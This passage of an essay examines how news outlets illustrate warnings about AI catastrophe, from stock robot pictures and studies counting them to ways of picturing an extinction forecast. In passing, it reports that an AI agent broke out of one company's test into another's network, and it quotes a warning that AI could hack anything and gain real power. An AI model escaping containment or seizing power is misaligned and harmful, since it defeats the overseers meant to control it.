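people, where s is the standard deviation of the answers and d is the difference that the researchers hope to find. Suppose s is one point on a five-point scale. Detecting a quarter of a point, roughly what five headlines about catastrophe achieved for Hoes and Gilardi, takes about 250 people per group. A single picture probably does less than that. Detecting a tenth of a point takes about 1,570 per group, or nearly 8,000 for all five groups, which is still fewer people than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

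Even then, the experiment couldn't show whether the Terminator attracts readers. To find that out, researchers would need to count the clicks under each picture. Any follow-up survey would need to question a random sample of everyone who had the story on their screen, not just those who clicked, because a still from a film may attract different readers than a photograph of a scientist.

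## Why do newsrooms keep using robot pictures, and what else could they show?

Journalists who put robots on stories about AI often know that the pictures are poor. Marina Adami interviewed Maggie Mustaklem, an Oxford researcher who studies images of AI, for the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* Adami admitted in the piece that she had used such pictures herself. She wrote that AI is hard to depict unless an editor settles for a chatbot on a screen or a company's logo. A robot looks like a safe option by comparison.

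Mustaklem objected that newsrooms put robots on articles about language models, though nobody would put a photograph of a pear on an article about apples. But language models are harder to picture than apples. A former magazine editor, commenting under *Generative AI models generate AI hype*, an article criticising pictures of AI, found it very hard to illustrate something, such as an algorithm, that "doesn't actually exist in the material world". Writers therefore use metaphors, and the editor didn't see how to avoid them and still connect the picture clearly to the text.

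### Deadlines and stock libraries

Mustaklem thinks newsrooms use robots mainly because stock libraries offer little else. These libraries are full of blue brains, cyborgs and robots touching screens of code, and their pictures of AI have hardly changed in 10 to 25 years. *Generative AI models generate AI hype* reports a small check from about 2022, in which 11 of the first 20 results for "artificial intelligence" on the stock library Shutterstock showed robots or other humanlike figures. An editor in a hurry would probably see a robot first, but could find other pictures on the same page.

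Better Images of AI, a British project, commissions pictures from artists and lets anyone reuse them. *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI* (Smith, 2025) describes a newer collection of openly licensed material that draws on cultural archives. Mustaklem admires the project's work, but when she needed pictures for a healthcare client, none of its images suited the subject.

The way newsrooms divide the work makes a poor match between picture and article more likely. The journalist knows what the AI in the article does, but Mustaklem says it would be very unusual for a journalist to help choose the final picture, because a separate department does that. She advises writers on deadline to work out what kind of AI the story is about and give a few keywords to whoever picks the image.

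Newsrooms also reuse pictures. Al Jazeera reused 1,703 of its images for news stories in one year, according to a count it made for an article published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. *Getty Images launches a new AI tool* describes software that reads an article, suggests pictures and learns from the ones an editor selects. If the editor has usually chosen robots, such a tool may well keep suggesting them.

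Editors also need readers to recognise a picture at a glance, and stock images are meant to bring a familiar category to mind quickly. Most people will connect a metal face with AI sooner than they will a server or a page of mathematics. BBC News Labs' *Guiding Hand* says the BBC's research found that audiences use pictures to decide which stories to read. Sue Vágó, the head of design at BBC News, has trained journalists to choose bold images and crop them closely, and a robot's face suits that advice well.

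In an AIhub (2022) discussion among AI researchers, one participant assumed that journalists want a picture to attract a general audience, whether or not it is relevant. Another said that photographers sometimes visit the lab and take nice pictures of its robots and people, so researchers supply some of the robots in these pictures.

None of this shows that robots attract more readers than other pictures do. The BBC found that pictures matter, which would apply equally to a striking portrait. Mustaklem suggested that better pictures might increase engagement by helping people understand the story.

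Image generators could give editors an alternative to stock libraries, but they were trained partly on the same pictures. *Generative AI models generate AI hype* tested Stable Diffusion, then a new generator, by requesting 20 images for each of four phrases about AI. For every phrase, more than 90% of the images contained humanlike figures, and adding "in healthcare" or "in science" made little difference. When Adami asked ChatGPT for an image of recent developments in AI, it produced a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens.

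A more specific request can solve this. An image generator asked for a doctor looking at a scan on a computer will probably produce that, whereas one asked for "artificial intelligence in healthcare" tends to produce a cliché. RMIT's *Australian media need generative AI policies to help navigate misinformation and disinformation* reports that some photo editors would use generated images where the stock pictures are poor, such as for bitcoin, which also has no obvious appearance. According to DW Innovation's *The visual AI revolution that isn't yet*, replacing generic stock photographs is already a recurring use of generated images in news.

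### How common are the robots?

Complaints about robot pictures usually rest on examples, but a few researchers have counted what pictures of AI show. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 pictures from articles about AI in six German newspapers and magazines. They compared 2019 with the year after ChatGPT's release and recorded every object visible in each picture.

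People were the most common subject in both periods, at about 45% of the objects. They were usually the scientists, managers or artists the article was about. Robots fell from 16% of the objects to 7%, while computers rose from 9% to 13%. The 668 pictures from the later period contained 67 robots, nearly all of them humanlike, so at most about one picture in ten showed a robot.

Other studies found different results. *The thousand faces of images in AI news* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used software to sort pictures from AITopics, a website that collects news about AI. According to Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, robots were the most common type of picture and became more common between 2015 and 2019. They also cite a study of American and Chinese news photographs, in which people appeared in 72% of the *New York Times*'s AI pictures and 85% of *China Daily*'s. The results may differ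 because the studies covered different outlets and years, and a general collection of web articles probably relies on stock images more than a German weekly does.

These studies covered AI stories of every kind, so they don't show how often a warning of extinction comes with a picture of a robot. One German result suggests that robots may be more common with such warnings. Newspapers often used robots to symbolize AI in general when an article named no particular technology, and warnings about future systems often don't name one. By contrast, only 8% of the articles on generative AI, such as ChatGPT, had a picture of a robot.

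Krause's *Robots and Code* (2024) looked specifically at German stories about the risks of AI, from January to September 2024. He observed that journalists still use science-fiction images such as robots, androids and code, particularly when they describe dangers to society and humanity. But he studied selected articles, so his work doesn't supply the missing figure either.

### Warnings from 2025 and 2026

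SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) reprinted the University of Zurich's announcement of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines about AI, and added its own picture, labelled "Evil Artificial Intelligence Robot". The picture fits the story badly, since the caption directly beneath it says that most people worry far more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. One reader commented that people have become desensitised to AI because its classic threats "only come from movies".

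In late February 2026, the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* put a humanlike head on its cover with the words "Deadly Intelligence". Half of the head was a metal skull with a glowing red eye. The article inside covered cyberattacks that used language models, drones over Ukraine, autonomous combat jets and Chinese robots, and warned that AI was as dangerous as the invention of the atomic bomb. HIIG's *Forget the "killing machine"* (2026), a blog post from an internet research institute in Berlin, criticizes the cover for making AI both human and demonic, and argues that only something that looks like an agent "can be feared like one". The post, which has a picture of an erupting volcano at the top, also argues that AI is not a force of nature that descends on society from outside.

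Newsrooms had more pictures to choose from after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, because the warning now came from a particular person at a particular company. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) used an image of a tweet. Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) used a Reuters picture of the logos of Anthropic and the US Department of War. The Reuters picture contained no robot, but a reader who looked only at it might have expected a story about a military contract.

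*Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026), HotHardware's article on the resignation, uses a photograph whose file name describes Anthropic's office. In 2023 the same site illustrated the extinction statement with a robot finger. The office photograph shows where some of the people worried about the danger work, though it doesn't show the danger itself.

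In October the Danish newspaper *B.T.* returned to the same warnings. Andersen (2026), in *AI-chefer slog alarm om menneskeheden* ("AI bosses sounded the alarm about humanity"), quoted Coxon's warning that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and gain real power. The pictures, from a former Ukrainian defence minister, were impressions of humanlike robots at war. They were relevant to part of the article, because a Ukrainian official had told the paper that AI might control such robots in ten years. But Flemming Splidsboel, the researcher Andersen asked about the danger, said he wasn't very worried about humanlike robots turning on people. He was more afraid that armed forces would use AI in their decisions and that a simple situation would then escalate much too quickly.

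### Can a picture of a forecast be honest?

The usual advice to editors comes from *Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023), a guide based on discussions with more than 100 people in technology, the media, research and the arts. It advises them to avoid humanlike robots, glowing brains, science-fiction references and variations on Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*, in which two hands almost touch. It also advises them to consider whether the story needs a picture of AI at all, and whether the picture shows the particular technology or effect the story discusses.

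The guide's rule about honesty is harder to apply to a warning. According to the guide's summary, a picture should show accurately what the technology can do, "and nothing more". The warnings concern what AI might do later, so a strict reading rules out any picture of the danger, including human extinction, until it has happened. In June 2026, a drawing of an AI agent breaking out of one company's test and into another's network would have gone beyond what most editors knew AI could do. By the end of July, it would have fairly illustrated the news from Hugging Face.

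The advice on a later page of the guide is less strict and only rules out extrapolating "into an unlikely future". This would allow a picture of a likely one, but people disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. "Unlikely" is also the wrong test for a disaster this large, because someone could accept Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% and still call extinction unlikely, even though a risk that high would belong on the front page.

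The guide also calls fears of AI overthrowing humans "misplaced" and describes AI technologies as "highly specialised". The second description was already debatable in 2023 and fits the agents of 2026 poorly. Editors who follow the guide closely may be taking a side in the argument they are reporting. AI Myths' *AI = shiny humanoid robots* avoids this problem with a simpler rule, which is to use pictures of humanoid robots only for articles explicitly about them. That rules out the Terminator without requiring editors to decide whether the warning is true.

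The best reply in the guide's defense is that an editor can illustrate a story about a forecast without depicting the predicted future, by showing the person who made the forecast or some of the evidence for it. The guide allows for this by asking whether a picture of AI is necessary. The text can then describe the future, which it does better than a picture because a writer can include "if", "by 2036" or "a one in ten chance", while a photograph of a ruined city looks the same whether the chance of ruin is 1% or 90%.

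A photograph of a scientist avoids most of the difficulty, but someone scrolling past it can't tell that the article is about extinction, and they will learn nothing about the danger unless they read the headline. An editor who wants to show the danger itself could use a diagram of one possible sequence of events, labelled as a scenario. The diagram can include an "if" at each step and needn't give the software a face. One of the researchers in the AIhub discussion wanted better schematics for explaining the basic concepts of AI. An editor could also use a still from a campaign film such as *Slaughterbots*, though that would be partisan.

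### Four pictures for one sentence

An editor could illustrate the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 with a still of the Terminator, a photograph of some of the signatories, a picture of a data centre, or a plain card with the sentence on it. Nobody has tested these four pictures against one another, so the comparison below is based on what they show, and its last column is guesswork.

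| Picture | What it implies about the danger | What it leaves out | Whom it might attract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminator still | Armed machines will hunt people down | Software, and who gave the warning | People who know the film, including some who rarely read about AI |
| Signatories | Well-informed people take it seriously | What they are afraid of, and the experts who disagree | People who recognise the faces or follow the companies |
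| Data centre | It comes from an industry with buildings and owners | What the computers might do | People interested in business, energy or local planning |
| Text card | What the statement says | How extinction would happen | People who are already curious about AI |

The still is the only one of the four pictures that shows a threat to human life, and the statement is about a threat to everyone. This is an advantage with readers who see only the picture. But an android with a gun kills people one at a time, while the statement compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which can kill millions of people who never see an enemy.

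Hundreds of people signed the statement, so the editor has to choose whose faces to show, and the choice changes what the picture suggests. Geoffrey Hinton looks like a scientist who is worried about his own field. Sam Altman may look like a man admitting that his product is dangerous, or like one advertising how powerful it is. A row of executives would resemble the "white men in suits" that Dihal and Duarte want editors to avoid, because such pictures focus on power and not on what AI does. That objection is weaker here than for an article on medical AI, because the names on the statement were a large part of the news. Pictures of developers' cubicles, which Joanna Bryson wanted to see, would show more of the people who build AI, but few readers would know what they were looking at.

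A photograph of a data centre easily passes the honesty test. It also corrects the impression that AI is either a robot or something immaterial, because it shows machines that somebody owns and a government could inspect or shut down. But a windowless building doesn't look dangerous, and many readers would assume the story was about electricity.

The card can't misrepresent the statement, which is only 22 words long and fits on a phone, but the card is dull. At the BBC, Vágó trained journalists to use text in images sparingly and to check that people can read it. VandeHei and Allen's tweet shows that a newsroom will use words as a picture when the words are the news. A tweet also shows readers who wrote it, and a card would work better with a few of the signatories' names under the sentence.

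For this story, a photograph of Hinton or Yoshua Bengio is probably the best choice, as long as the headline mentions extinction. Readers can then see who is worried and about what. For a longer article on how AI might cause extinction, a diagram of the steps would help readers more than a portrait.
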